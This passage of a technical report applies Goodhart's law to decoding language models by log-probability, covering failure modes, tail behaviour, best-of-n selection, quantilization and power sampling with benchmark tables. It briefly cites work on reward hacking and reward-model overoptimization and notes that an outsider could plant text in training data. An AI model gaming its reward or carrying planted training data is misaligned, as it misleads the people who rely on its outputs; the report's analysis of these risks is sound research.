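Regressional failure comes from noise in the proxy, so it affects every imperfect proxy. In their simplest model, the proxy is the goal plus a normally distributed error, so an output with a very high proxy value probably has a large error as well as a high goal value. In the running example, "The dog sleeps." scores 0.12 nats above "The dog is sleeping." because its wording is more usual. A decoder that takes the highest score among many good translations is therefore partly selecting for usual wording, and its choice will be less good than you would expect from its score. But the decoder is also selecting for quality, so in this model a higher score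 never means a worse output on average. The ratings of GPT-2's continuations did fall at the top of the scale, so either the noise there has some other distribution or another kind of failure is at work. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) applies the same reasoning to reward models.

Extremal failure happens when selection moves into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two routes to it. One is model insufficiency, where a simplified measure fits well in the region where people observed it and badly elsewhere, as a straight line fits a short stretch of a curve. The other is a change in regime, where different causes operate at the extreme. The relationship between wind speed and height, for example, changes above the atmospheric boundary layer. Their equation for a change in regime is

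G = M + x if M ≤ a, and G = M + y if M > a

where G is the goal, M is the proxy and a is the point at which the regime changes.

Log-probability shows signs of both approximation error and a change in regime. A translation model may give a probability of 1 in 10,000 to ending a translation before the first word, when the right figure is below one in a billion. That error does no damage in ordinary output but ruins the highest-scoring output. GPT-2's continuations look more like a change in regime. Up to a log-probability of about −58, a higher score mostly meant fewer absurd words, but near the top of the range it mostly meant more copying from the opening.

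Yoshida and colleagues' exact searches suggest the same thing. When they fixed the length, the most probable outputs were nearly always fluent, so high log-probability did little harm among ordinary outputs. GPT-2's ratings could therefore have fallen because the mix of sensible continuations and copies changed. If sensible continuations were rated 4 out of 5 at every log-probability and copies were rated 2, the average would fall from about 4 to 2 as copies went from rare to universal, even though neither kind of text got worse.

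*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal failure to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and adds that "typical" outputs avoid extremal failure. The information argument in the previous section led to similar advice. Plain samples are a problem for both, because they mostly avoid the trap but still get low ratings.

Causal failure requires someone to change the system. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a regulator uses a model of wind speeds to place windmills and builds so many that the wind speed itself changes. A decoder only selects from a fixed list of texts, because the model's score for a text is the same whether or not the decoder returns it. This is true even of a repetition loop, where each copy makes the next more likely, because the complete text had the same score before the decoder produced it. Causal failure could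 enter later, if developers train a model to raise its own log-probability or if its outputs end up in the next model's training corpus.

Adversarial failure requires another agent with its own goals. The usual example is a story from colonial India, where the authorities supposedly paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward. Plain decoding has no such agent, because the model's parameters stay fixed and the search procedure optimizes only the score. Gao and colleagues left out adversarial failure because they considered the models of 2022 too weak for it. An outsider could still introduce it by planting text, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest. A small amount might be enough, since copied sentences did clear damage in Ott and colleagues' experiment when they made up only 1% of the training translations.

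*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, an online reply to an earlier version of the list, objects that "adversarial" is too broad a category and that regressional failure doesn't seem to be what Goodhart's original law was about. Dropping the regressional kind would barely weaken the argument about log-probability, since the likelihood trap depends on extremal failure.

### Goal, proxy and gap

Formal models of the law give each output a true value G and a score M. The gap between them is ξ = M − G, which is positive when the score is too high. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses the opposite sign, G − M. To apply this to log-probability, one must first convert it to the same units as the ratings.

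In the simplest case, G and ξ are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and variances a and b. To find the average goal among outputs with a given score m, split the goal into a part proportional to the score and a remainder:

G = kM + R

The covariance of R with M is a − k(a + b), which is zero when k = a/(a + b). For jointly normal variables, zero covariance implies independence, so with this k the remainder averages zero whatever the score. Therefore

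E[G | M = m] = a/(a + b) × m

and the average gap makes up the rest, b/(a + b) × m. The goal keeps rising with the score, only more slowly.

If the two variances are equal, half of every gain in score is real. The next table assumes that both variances equal 1 and that a decoder uses best-of-n, drawing n outputs and keeping the one with the highest score.

| Samples drawn | Average score of the chosen output | Average goal of the chosen output | Average goal of the best output drawn |
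|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The gap grows as quickly as the goal does, so the score becomes more and more overoptimistic, but the chosen output continues to improve.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, let the goal and the gap depend on each other. If their covariance is c, the slope becomes (a + c)/(a + b + 2c). They assume that the goal varies more than the gap, which keeps the slope positive. Without that assumption it can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the goal falls by 0.25 for each unit of score. But the slope is the same at every score, so a higher score would predict a lower goal among ordinary outputs too. A jointly normal model therefore cannot produce ratings that rise until the score reaches −58 and then fall.

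In the normal case, the correlation between score and goal within the selected group shrinks towards zero as selection tightens, because the scores become nearly equal while the gaps between score and goal still vary. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the correlation shrinks extremely slowly. This helps interpret Yan and colleagues' earlier finding that translation models ranked their ten most probable outputs little better than chance. The goal can still be rising when the correlation at the top is near zero, so their finding doesn't by itself show that selection has done any harm.

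### Light tails, heavy tails and dependence

Outside the normal case, the effect of strong selection depends largely on how quickly large gaps become rare. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x.

Suppose good outputs have a goal value of 1, poor ones have a goal value of 0, and the two are equally common. A decoder accepts only outputs that score above a threshold m. It therefore accepts a good output if the gap, meaning the score minus the goal value, exceeds m − 1, and a poor output if the gap exceeds m. Dividing a good output's chance of acceptance by a poor output's chance gives the number of good outputs accepted for each poor one.

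| Threshold | Normal gap | Exponential gap | Power-law gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.0 | 2.7 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 110 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 15,000 | 2.7 | 1.4 |

The normal gap has a standard deviation of 1, the exponential gap has a mean of 1, and the power-law gap exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for any x above 1. With a normal gap, a high threshold excludes nearly all poor outputs. With an exponential gap, raising the threshold doesn't change the proportion of good to poor outputs that pass, because a gap one unit larger is always 2.7 times less likely. With a power-law gap, good outputs lose their advantage as the threshold rises, because both good and poor outputs need an enormous gap to pass and one unit of real quality hardly affects their chances.

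El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove results of this sort for a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the gap between score and goal follows an exponential distribution, the average goal value rises to a plateau as selection gets stronger, which they call a weak Goodhart's law. If the gap follows a power law, the average rises and then falls back to that of unselected outputs. Score and goal are then negatively correlated among the top candidates, which they call a strong Goodhart's law. If the goal also follows a power law, the result depends on whether the goal or the gap has the heavier tail.

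For heavy-tailed gaps, they suggest keeping at least the top fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of candidates, where ρ is the overall correlation between score and goal. A correlation of 0.9 would justify choosing from the top 48%, and 0.99 from the top 14%. Choosing from the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is only a rough guide: in one of their examples, where the goal also had a power-law tail, it put the limit at about one candidate in 256, but harm began only at about one in four million.

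*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves more general results for selection by a threshold when the goal and the gap are independent. If the gap has a heavy tail and the goal's tail is sufficiently lighter, the average goal among selected outputs approaches the average before selection as the threshold rises. If the gap's tail is lighter than any exponential and the goal has no upper limit, that average grows without limit.

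Majka and El-Mhamdi sort the possible outcomes into four.

| Outcome | Correlation between score and goal among top outputs | Average goal as selection tightens |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Stays positive | Approaches its maximum |
| Benign | Falls to zero | Approaches its maximum |
| Weak | Not part of the definition | Stays below a level short of its maximum |
| Strong | Not part of the definition | Approaches its minimum |

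Their definition of a strong outcome is stricter than the 2024 paper's, which requires only a negative correlation. English–German translation comes close to meeting the stricter definition, since exact search returned an empty translation for more than half of the sentences. The falling ratings of GPT-2's most probable continuations fit the looser definition. In grammar correction, quality levelled off as beams widened, which is at worst a weak outcome.

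Heavy tails probably don't explain why log-probability breaks under strong selection, because a log-probability can't exceed zero and so its upper tail is bounded. Kwa and colleagues point out that no score over a finite set of texts can be strictly heavy-tailed, though a score may behave as if it were in practice if it reaches large enough values.

A likelier explanation is that the gap depends on the goal, with the largest gaps among bad outputs. Kwa and colleagues give an example without any heavy tails. The goal is normal with a variance of 1. When it lies between −1 and 1, the gap is normal with a variance of 4, and otherwise the gap is zero. The score is right on average at every level of quality. Yet almost every output with a very high score has a goal of 1 or less, because a lucky gap is a more likely route to such a score than outstanding quality. (The paper gives zero as the limit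 of the average goal, but the limit is 1.)

When the gap and the goal are dependent, a lighter tail can also make the outcome worse instead of better. In one of Majka and El-Mhamdi's examples, large gaps occur with low values of the goal, and the average goal falls in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where m is the threshold and a larger b means a lighter tail. Raising the threshold tenfold divides the average goal by 100 when b = 3 and by 1,000 when b = 4. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the goal falls without limit, although the gap averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal.

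They also ran a small simulation of a recommendation system. The score underestimated how addictive the recommendations were, but its correlation with the true value was still 0.8 across 100,000 candidate algorithms. The algorithm with the highest score had a true value of 986, while the best algorithm had a true value of 56,539. A high correlation over all candidates is therefore weak evidence that the top-scoring candidate is good. Empty and copied outputs may be a similar case. They are too rare to affect the overall correlation much, but a search for the maximum still finds them.

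### Measuring selection pressure

Wang and colleagues describe strong optimisation of a reward model as pushing outputs into low-density regions, which the reward model's training data hardly covered. When the optimisation target is log-probability, each output in the corresponding region is more probable than any ordinary output, but there are so few of them that sampling seldom produces one. A decoder reaches them more often the harder it selects for log-probability.

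Best-of-n makes this easy to vary, because a larger n means stronger selection. Researchers usually convert n into a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which here measures how far the distribution of chosen outputs has moved from plain sampling. The standard formula is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula can be derived by giving each output a rank u, the share of samples that score lower. The rank of a single sample is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the highest of n ranks has the density n × uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average of log n + (n − 1) log u under that density. Since log u averages −1/n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

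In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, outputs beyond the turning point held less than 0.5% of GPT-2's probability. If they held exactly 0.5%, best-of-n selection by log-probability would return one of them with probability 1 − 0.995ⁿ, the chance that at least one of the n samples is beyond the turning point.

| Samples drawn | KL divergence (nats) | Chance that the chosen output lies beyond the turning point |
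|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 1.40 | 5% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 39% |
| 200 | 4.30 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99% |

Choosing the most probable of ten samples is fairly safe, but choosing from a thousand almost always selects one past the turning point. Zhang and colleagues did not run this experiment, and using a single percentage for all openings simplifies their data. For some openings, nearly half the samples scored above −58, so even best-of-10 would almost always pick one of them, though a cutoff at −58 seems to have removed the better samples.

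*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the standard formula gives only an upper bound on the true divergence. The formula is accurate as long as the n samples are unlikely to include duplicates. If a model has two outputs, each with probability one half, the formula's value grows without limit as n increases, but the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats.

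In general, the divergence levels off at minus the log-probability of the highest-scoring output. When the score is log-probability, that output is the mode. For a translation model whose mode is an empty output with a log-probability of −9.21, the divergence can't exceed 9.21 nats, and best-of-n needs about 10,000 samples for a 63% chance of finding the mode. For a grammar correction whose mode holds 40% of the probability, the limit is 0.92 nats, and ten samples include the mode more than 99% of the time. In grammar correction, returning the mode therefore departs much less from ordinary sampling than it does in translation, which may be one reason it does less harm.

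Gao and colleagues warn against using divergence to compare different methods of optimisation, and decoding provides a clear example. A decoder that always returns the same output y has a divergence of −log p(y). In the earlier 20-token example, a narrow beam search returns the good translation and has a divergence of 10.22 nats. Exact search is more thorough but returns a worse output, the empty one, and its divergence is lower, at 9.21 nats.

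### Sampling from the top fraction

If strong selection does the damage, a decoder could select less strongly. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a general method for this called quantilization, which MIRI announced in *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer ranks the options by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction q, where options that are ordinarily more common are still more likely to be picked. Taylor illustrates the danger of strong selection with a program that is designed to make money on the stock market without taking into account whether it causes a crash.

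Sampling from the top fraction q multiplies the ordinary probability of each remaining option by 1/q. An empty translation that plain sampling returns once in 10,000 attempts would come up once in 1,000 with q = 10% and once in 100 with q = 1%. Exact search would return it every time. In the GPT-2 example, q = 10% would put 5% of outputs beyond the turning point, about the same as best-of-10. The quantilizer's share stays at 5% no matter how many samples it ranks, while the best-of-n share rises with each additional sample. A smaller q would also raise the share, and at q = 0.5% every output would lie beyond the turning point.

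Top-p sampling similarly drops the least probable options and samples from the rest, but it does so one token at a time. With p = 0.9, a token's probability can rise by a factor of at most 1/0.9 at each step. A whole output can therefore become up to 24 times as likely over 30 tokens, and more than a billion times as likely over 200. Top-k sampling has no fixed limit on this increase, even for a single token, because the k most probable tokens may hold only a small part of the probability.

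Token-level methods did well in Zhang and colleagues' comparison despite these looser limits. When quality mattered more than diversity, raters preferred top-p sampling to top-k sampling, and top-k sampling to temperature alone. All three beat selective sampling, the researchers' own whole-output method.

Selective sampling is close to a direct test of the Goodhart reading. It rejects every sample whose log-probability is above a cutoff, which Zhang and colleagues set at the turning point. Below the cutoff, it accepts more probable samples more often. It consistently did worse than every other method, though it should have worked well if extremal failure were the only problem, because it removes the extreme and follows log-probability everywhere else. Part of the reason is that it used the same cutoff for all openings. Raters had also seen differences between samples with the same total log-probability,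 so the score didn't fully capture quality even well below the turning point.

### Objections

Calling a failure Goodhart's law doesn't explain its cause. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) separates two sources of the gap between what developers want and what a model does. Training may produce a model that falls short of its objective, because the model is too small, the data is limited or the optimisation is incomplete. The objective may also differ from what the developers intended, even if the model satisfies it perfectly. The formal models don't distinguish these sources, since both add to ξ. People who blame the trained model for the likelihood trap attribute it to imperfect training, while those who blame the search for the mode attribute it to a mismatched objective.

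Suppose one translation model copies the source because its training data contains copies, while another returns empty output because it uses the same end marker for sentences of every length. Goodhart's law describes both failures equally well, but the first model needs cleaner data and the second needs a different design. The law does predict that weaker selection should help in both cases. Results with narrow beams support this prediction, although the other two views also predict it.

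Maier and colleagues also argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and that developers should therefore limit how far they optimise general-purpose AI systems. The evidence on log-probability fits the first claim, since Zhang and colleagues found their turning point only by collecting ratings. Maier and colleagues consider a strong Goodhart effect the plausible default under strong optimisation, but grammar correction shows that not every search for the mode produces one.

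Another objection is that log-probability was never a measure of quality. Accurate probabilities measure how often each text occurs, including the most probable text, so the measure has not failed but has been used for the wrong purpose. Manheim and Garrabrant's definition can accommodate this objection because it requires only a statistical relationship between the proxy and the goal. GPT-2 meets that requirement, since ratings of its text rose with log-probability over most of the range.

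The objection is stronger for models whose log-probability doesn't track human judgements even on ordinary outputs. For the preference-trained summarisation model described earlier, log-probability predicted labelers' choices no better than chance. Those summaries were ordinary samples, so selection on log-probability can't explain the result.

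## The view that likelihood is a sound guide when answers are right or wrong

Most of the evidence against log-probability comes from translations, stories and summaries, where many outputs are acceptable and readers prefer some to others. A mathematics problem usually has one right answer, and a program either passes its tests or fails them. The IBM group's argument for choosing the most probable candidate assumed a single right answer, so it should be strongest for tasks like these. Since 2024, several groups have argued that language models already tend to assign correct solutions a higher probability than wrong ones, and that ordinary sampling makes poor use of this.

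### Hidden knowledge

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, ask why models can improve by training on their own outputs when this can't give them new information. A common explanation is that models contain knowledge that sampling rarely reveals, and Huang and colleagues propose looking for it in the solutions to which a model assigns the highest probability. A model can quickly compute the log-probability of a finished solution, but finding the most probable solution is NP-hard in the worst case, which means that nobody knows a fast method that always works. The model may therefore almost never write its most probable solution.

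Huang and colleagues use the term sharpening for any process that shifts a model's probability towards responses that the model itself scores highly. The score can be the log-probability of the whole response, which requires no human or checking program. They tested the simplest version, best-of-n, by drawing 50 responses to each question and keeping the most probable one. Across seven models and six tasks, this often gave more correct answers than greedy decoding. On competition mathematics, correct responses from the small model Phi-3.5-Mini had noticeably higher log-probabilities than incorrect ones.

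The number of samples sharpening needs depends on the mode's probability. If the mode has a probability of 1%, drawing it once takes about 100 attempts on average. Huang and colleagues define a coverage coefficient, the average over questions of 1/p(y* | x), where y* is the mode. They prove that, in the worst case, any method that learns only by drawing and scoring samples needs more of them as this coefficient grows.

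At the other extreme, if the mode has more than half the probability, greedy decoding always finds it. The outputs that depart from the mode at any given step have less than half the probability in total, so the mode's next token is always the most probable. Sharpening whole outputs can therefore improve on greedy decoding only when no single output has more than half the probability.

These theorems concern how to reach the mode, and they assume that the mode is a good answer. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is tacit. When they apply the theory to language models, they also treat all responses as having the same length, which leaves out the short and empty outputs that caused serious problems in translation.

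### The power distribution

Best-of-n returns only the top-scoring sample. A gentler way to sharpen is to raise the probability of every complete output to a power α above one and rescale the results:

p_α(y | x) = p(y | x)^α / Σ p(z | x)^α

The sum runs over all possible outputs z. This is the power distribution. With α = 1 it is the model's own distribution, and as α grows without limit, all the probability moves to the mode. With α = 4, an output that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, show that the power distribution is also the one that maximises

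average log-probability + entropy / α

so a higher α gives up more variety in exchange for more probable outputs.

Sampling from the power distribution differs from sampling at a temperature of 1/α, which acts on one token at a time. The next table compares a temperature of 0.5 with a power of 2, using the earlier four-output example from Zhang and colleagues.

| Output | Model's probability | Temperature 0.5 | Power 2 |
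|---|---|---|---|
| A, then the less likely token | 0.10 | 0.029 | 0.034 |
| A, then the more likely token | 0.40 | 0.471 | 0.542 |
| B, then either of two tokens | 0.25 each | 0.250 each | 0.212 each |
| All outputs beginning with A | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.576 |
| All outputs beginning with B | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.424 |

For the power distribution, the squared probabilities of the outputs beginning with A are 0.01 and 0.16, which add up to 0.17. Those of the other two outputs add up to 0.125. Dividing each sum by their total of 0.295 gives 0.576 for the outputs beginning with A and 0.424 for the other two.

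Temperature sampling sums the probabilities of all continuations of a token and then raises the sum to a power, while the power distribution raises the probability of each complete output to the power before summing. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, argue that this difference matters for reasoning. The power distribution favours a first step that leads to a few highly probable solutions over one that leads to many improbable ones. In a proof, a tempting opening move may have a high total probability even though every argument that follows from it is unlikely.

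### Gains without training or a checker

Nobody can compute the sum over all outputs, but a sampler can avoid it by comparing two outputs at a time. Karan and Du use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method from statistics. The program writes a draft, picks a random position in it and rewrites everything from there on. It then accepts the new version with probability

min(1, [p(new)^α × q(old)] / [p(old)^α × q(new)])

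where q is the probability of producing each version by this kind of rewriting. If the rewriting uses plain sampling, q cancels one factor of p, and the ratio becomes (p(new)/p(old))^(α−1). With α = 4, a new version that is one nat less probable than the old one has a 5% chance of acceptance, and a more probable version always replaces the old one. After enough steps, the drafts follow the power distribution.

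Karan and Du extend the solution by 192 tokens at a time and attempt ten rewrites at a temperature of 0.25 after each extension. They estimate that an average solution takes nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

They compared the method with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that raises the probability of solutions whose final answers pass an automatic check. The benchmarks were MATH500 (500 competition mathematics problems), HumanEval (164 programming tasks scored by running tests on the code) and GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions). The table gives the percentage of correct answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The GRPO version was trained on mathematics problems.

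| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Temperature 0.25 | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling, α = 4 | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

Power sampling came close to GRPO in mathematics and science and beat it in programming, without training or a program to check answers. With another model, Phi-3.5-mini, GRPO training on mathematics lowered the programming score from 21.3% to 13.4%, while power sampling raised it to 73.2%. Power sampling also continued to produce varied outputs when repeated. It clearly beat GRPO when Karan and Du gave each method several attempts at every mathematics problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right.

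This is the strongest evidence for log-probability in this report so far. However, a temperature of 0.25 already gave 68% to 77% of the improvement over plain sampling in the table, and sharpening whole outputs added another 4 to 6 points. Much of the benefit therefore comes from avoiding unlikely tokens, which is a good idea under every view of the likelihood trap.

A better sampler can raise scores further. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in a paper also called *Reasoning with Sampling*, point out that a cut at a random position usually falls in the middle of a routine calculation, so rewriting from there changes only details. Their sampler cuts more often where the entropy of the next token has just risen, which is often where the solution could go a different way. When they regenerated solutions from points with large rises in entropy, 63% of the final answers were distinct, compared with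 47% from points with small rises. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the new cuts raised the MATH500 score from 73.1% to 79.0% in their own runs. On AIME26, a much harder set of competition problems, the score rose from 9.5% to 13.1%, compared with 4.8% for plain sampling.

Power sampling generates many more tokens than a single sample, so Zhou and colleagues also gave best-of-n the same number of tokens. Best-of-n returned the response with the highest average log-probability per token. Their sampler scored higher than best-of-n in all six comparisons with plain samples and in five of six with low-temperature samples. This is good evidence that how a sampler searches for probable solutions matters, and that drawing more samples isn't always as effective.

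### When a higher power helps

Whether sharpening improves answers depends on a simple condition. Let f(y) be any feature of an output, such as its length or whether it is correct. Its average under the power distribution is

F(α) = Σ f(y) p(y)^α / Σ p(y)^α

The derivative of p^α with respect to α is p^α × log p. Applying the quotient rule to F gives

dF/dα = average of (f × log p) − (average of f) × (average of log p)

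where all the averages are under the power distribution at the current α. The right-hand side is the covariance between the feature and log-probability. The average of a feature therefore rises with the power exactly when the feature has a positive covariance with log-probability, and falls when the covariance is negative. Zenn and Geiping give this result for any feature. If shorter outputs tend to be more probable, for example, a higher power makes outputs shorter on average.

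Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, work out the case of correctness. Let P be the probability that a sample is correct, and let f be 1 for correct responses and 0 for incorrect ones. The average of f × log p is then P times the average log-probability of correct responses, and the covariance simplifies to

dP/dα = P(1 − P) × (average log p of correct responses − average log p of incorrect responses)

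More sharpening helps if correct responses are more probable on average than incorrect ones. It has little effect when the model is almost always right or almost always wrong, because P(1 − P) is then close to zero.

The averages change as α rises, so sharpening can help at first and then do harm. Suppose a model can write four correct solutions to a problem, each with a probability of 0.10 and all ending in the same answer. One wrong solution has a probability of 0.15. Another 45 wrong solutions, all with different answers, have a probability of 0.01 each.

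| Power α | Correct solutions | Attractive wrong solution | All other wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 15.0% | 45.0% |
| 2 | 59.7% | 33.6% | 6.7% |
| 4 | 44.1% | 55.8% | Under 0.1% |
| 8 | 13.5% | 86.5% | Under 0.1% |

At first, sharpening mostly removes the rare mistakes, and accuracy rises. Once they are gone, further sharpening mostly shifts probability from the correct solutions to the attractive wrong one. Xiao and colleagues prove that, as α grows without limit, accuracy depends only on whether the most probable correct solution is more probable than the most probable wrong one. In this example, accuracy rises and then falls, as human judgements of quality do in the likelihood trap, even though every solution is either right or wrong.

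The best amount of sharpening also differs between real questions. Xiao and colleagues tested five powers from 1 to 16 on 20 problems from MATH500. Accuracy on one problem was highest at 16, while accuracy on another was already perfect at 2. On average, accuracy was 17 percentage points lower with a fixed power of 4, and 13 points lower with a fixed power of 2, than with the best power for each problem. Twenty problems are too few to estimate these averages precisely, but they show that a setting that works on average can be far from the best for a particular question.

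Nobody knows which responses are correct when a model is in use, so Xiao and colleagues adjust the power according to how much the sampled answers agree. If answers that agree with many others also have higher log-probabilities, the method raises the power. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the method scored 81.4% on MATH500, against 74.8% for a fixed power of 4. The comparison is not quite fair, because the method returns the most common answer from a group of samples, which usually improves accuracy by itself.

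### Four ways to measure the relationship

Zenn and Geiping tested how well log-probability predicts correctness in open models from the Qwen and Olmo families. They used eight decoding methods and six question sets covering mathematics, science, medicine, programming, general knowledge and instruction following. Their main contribution is to separate four comparisons that people easily confuse.

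| What they compared | Relationship between log-probability and correctness |
|---|---|
| Responses to different questions in the same dataset | Usually positive, and strongest in mathematics |
| Different responses to the same question | Centred on zero, except in mathematics, where it was positive on average |
| Different settings of one decoding method | Log-probability could nearly always be raised, but accuracy fell about as often as it rose |
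| Different decoding methods | No consistent relationship, and no method reliably beat low temperature |

The strongest results come from comparing different questions. On MATH500, the correlation between log-probability and accuracy was nearly perfect for one model. But Zenn and Geiping calculated it by sorting the responses by log-probability, dividing them into ten groups and correlating the groups' averages. Averaging removes most of the scatter, so log-probability can predict the accuracy of a large group very well and still be a poor guide to whether a single response is correct.

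The relationship between log-probability and correctness was also stronger where models were more accurate. Across datasets, methods and models, the correlation between accuracy and the strength of this relationship was 0.66 for base models, which have had no training beyond learning to predict text, and 0.59 for models with further training. Responses to a single question showed a similar trend. Log-probability is therefore more useful on questions the model already answers fairly well than on those where a user would most want help.

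### Easy questions and hard questions

A positive correlation between log-probability and correctness across questions doesn't show that the more probable answer to a given question is more likely to be right. Suppose a model answers two questions many times each. Its answers to the easy question have an average log-probability of −20, and 90% are correct. Its answers to the hard question have an average of −60, and 20% are correct. Suppose also that log-probability and correctness are unrelated within each question. Among all the answers combined, the more probable ones are usually correct because most of them are answers to the easy question. But for either question, choosing the most probable answer is no more accurate than choosing one at random.

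The covariance splits into two parts:

total covariance = average covariance within each question + covariance between the questions' averages

In the example, the part within questions is zero and the part between questions is 7. Decoding can use only the part within questions, because a decoder can choose a different answer but not an easier question. The part between questions is useful for other purposes, such as deciding which answers a person should check.

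Length probably adds to the effect in real datasets, since harder problems tend to need longer solutions, and longer solutions have lower log-probabilities. Huang and colleagues' comparison of correct and incorrect responses from Phi-3.5-Mini has the same weakness as the mixed dataset, because it pooled one sample from each of many problems. Their best-of-50 results are better evidence for sharpening because they involve choosing among answers to the same question.

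Power sampling can raise accuracy even though the relationship within questions is centred on zero, partly because its clearest gains were in mathematics, where the average was positive. The choice of samples also matters. Zenn and Geiping measured the relationship on 32 responses to each question, sampled at a temperature of 0.25, which already removes most of the very unlikely responses. Because the covariance condition applies at a particular level of sharpening, their results are mainly evidence about whether further sharpening would help. They are compatible with a large gain from the first, mild sharpening of plain samples. Karan and Du's results fit this reading, since accuracy on MATH500 changed little once α was above 2.

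### Whether the samplers reach their target

*A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) found that power samplers don't draw from the power distribution. Their gains are therefore not evidence for that distribution. In Karan and Du's sampler, the log-probabilities of two competing versions of a solution can differ by tens of nats, so at α = 4 the sampler accepts almost only changes that raise the log-probability. It reaches a highly probable solution and stays there.

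They found a similar problem in Power-SMC, a faster sampler that develops many partial solutions in parallel, gives each a weight and periodically copies those with the largest weights. With 64 partial solutions, the weights became so unequal within 64 tokens that the group was equivalent to only about eight independent samples. By the end, the 64 solutions had only six different beginnings. Changing α had little effect on how probable the results were.

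Talwar and colleagues then compared Power-SMC with several forms of best-of-n. One version generates 16 solutions at low temperature and, after every 64 tokens, keeps the four most probable and copies them, much like a beam search with some randomness. They also trained models directly to match the power distribution, to test the target without relying on a sampler. The table gives the percentage of MATH500 problems each method solved.

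| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, base | Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-trained | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 39.0 | 73.1 | 38.9 |
| Temperature 0.25 | 63.1 | 75.4 | 41.7 |
| Power-SMC | 70.6 | 76.9 | 46.6 |
| Best-of-n, total log-probability | 62.6 | 75.9 | 43.8 |
| Best-of-n, average per token | 67.2 | 77.0 | 43.8 |
| Best-of-n with copying | 70.0 | 76.9 | 45.6 |
| Model trained to match the power distribution | Failed | 78.4 | 43.6 |

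Best-of-n with copying recovered most of Power-SMC's gain over low temperature, including 6.9 of the 7.5 points for the base model. In science, Power-SMC scored within 1.5 points of low temperature for all three models, so there was little to recover. Talwar and colleagues conclude that power sampling works by finding probable solutions and that matching the power distribution contributes little.

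For the base model, choosing by total log-probability was slightly worse than taking a single low-temperature sample, while choosing by average log-probability per token gained 4.1 points. Total log-probability, the score used in the theory of sharpening, favours short outputs, which seems to have cancelled any benefit. Length normalisation helped here, as it did with translation.

The failure in the last row is the clearest link to the earlier evidence. When Talwar and colleagues trained the base model to match the power distribution, it collapsed into responses that were much too short. Existing samplers avoid this because they don't fully reach the power distribution, just as narrow beams work well in translation because they don't find the most likely translation. In Karan and Du's experiment, power sampling made mathematics solutions slightly longer, from an average of 600 tokens to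 679, which may be another sign that the sampler was not reaching the power distribution.

The instruction-trained model did not have this problem, and matching the power distribution gave it the best score of any method in both mathematics and science. Talwar and colleagues suggest that instruction training had made it better at producing answers of a suitable length. So whether the power distribution is a good target depends on the model.

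Talwar and colleagues' results do not settle the disagreement with Zhou and colleagues, whose sampler beat best-of-n in most comparisons with equal numbers of tokens. They did not test that sampler, and Zhou and colleagues did not test best-of-n with copying. Both sets of results support selecting fairly probable solutions, at least in mathematics.

### Probable solutions and probable answers

The IBM group argues for choosing the answer with the highest probability, but a reasoning model assigns probabilities to complete solutions. Many solutions can end in the same answer, and that answer's probability is the sum of theirs. In the example with four correct solutions, the correct answer has a probability of 0.40 and the attractive wrong answer 0.15, although the most probable single solution is wrong.

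A simple way to find the most probable answer is to sample several solutions and take the most common answer, which is called self-consistency or majority voting. With enough samples, voting in the example would choose the correct answer at α = 1. At α = 4, it would choose a wrong answer, with 55.8% of the votes, even though the share of correct solutions rises from 40.0% to 44.1%.

Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, found this effect in practice. They used three models with 4 to 9 billion parameters and drew eight solutions to each problem in olympiad mathematics, university physics and programming. They then compared an ordinary vote with one weighted to imitate the power distribution at α = 4. Weighted voting did worse in seven of the nine combinations of model and subject, including all six in mathematics and physics. In one of these settings, the average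 probability of a correct solution rose from 0.433 to 0.464, but the correct answer's average margin over its strongest competitor fell from 0.132 to −0.072.

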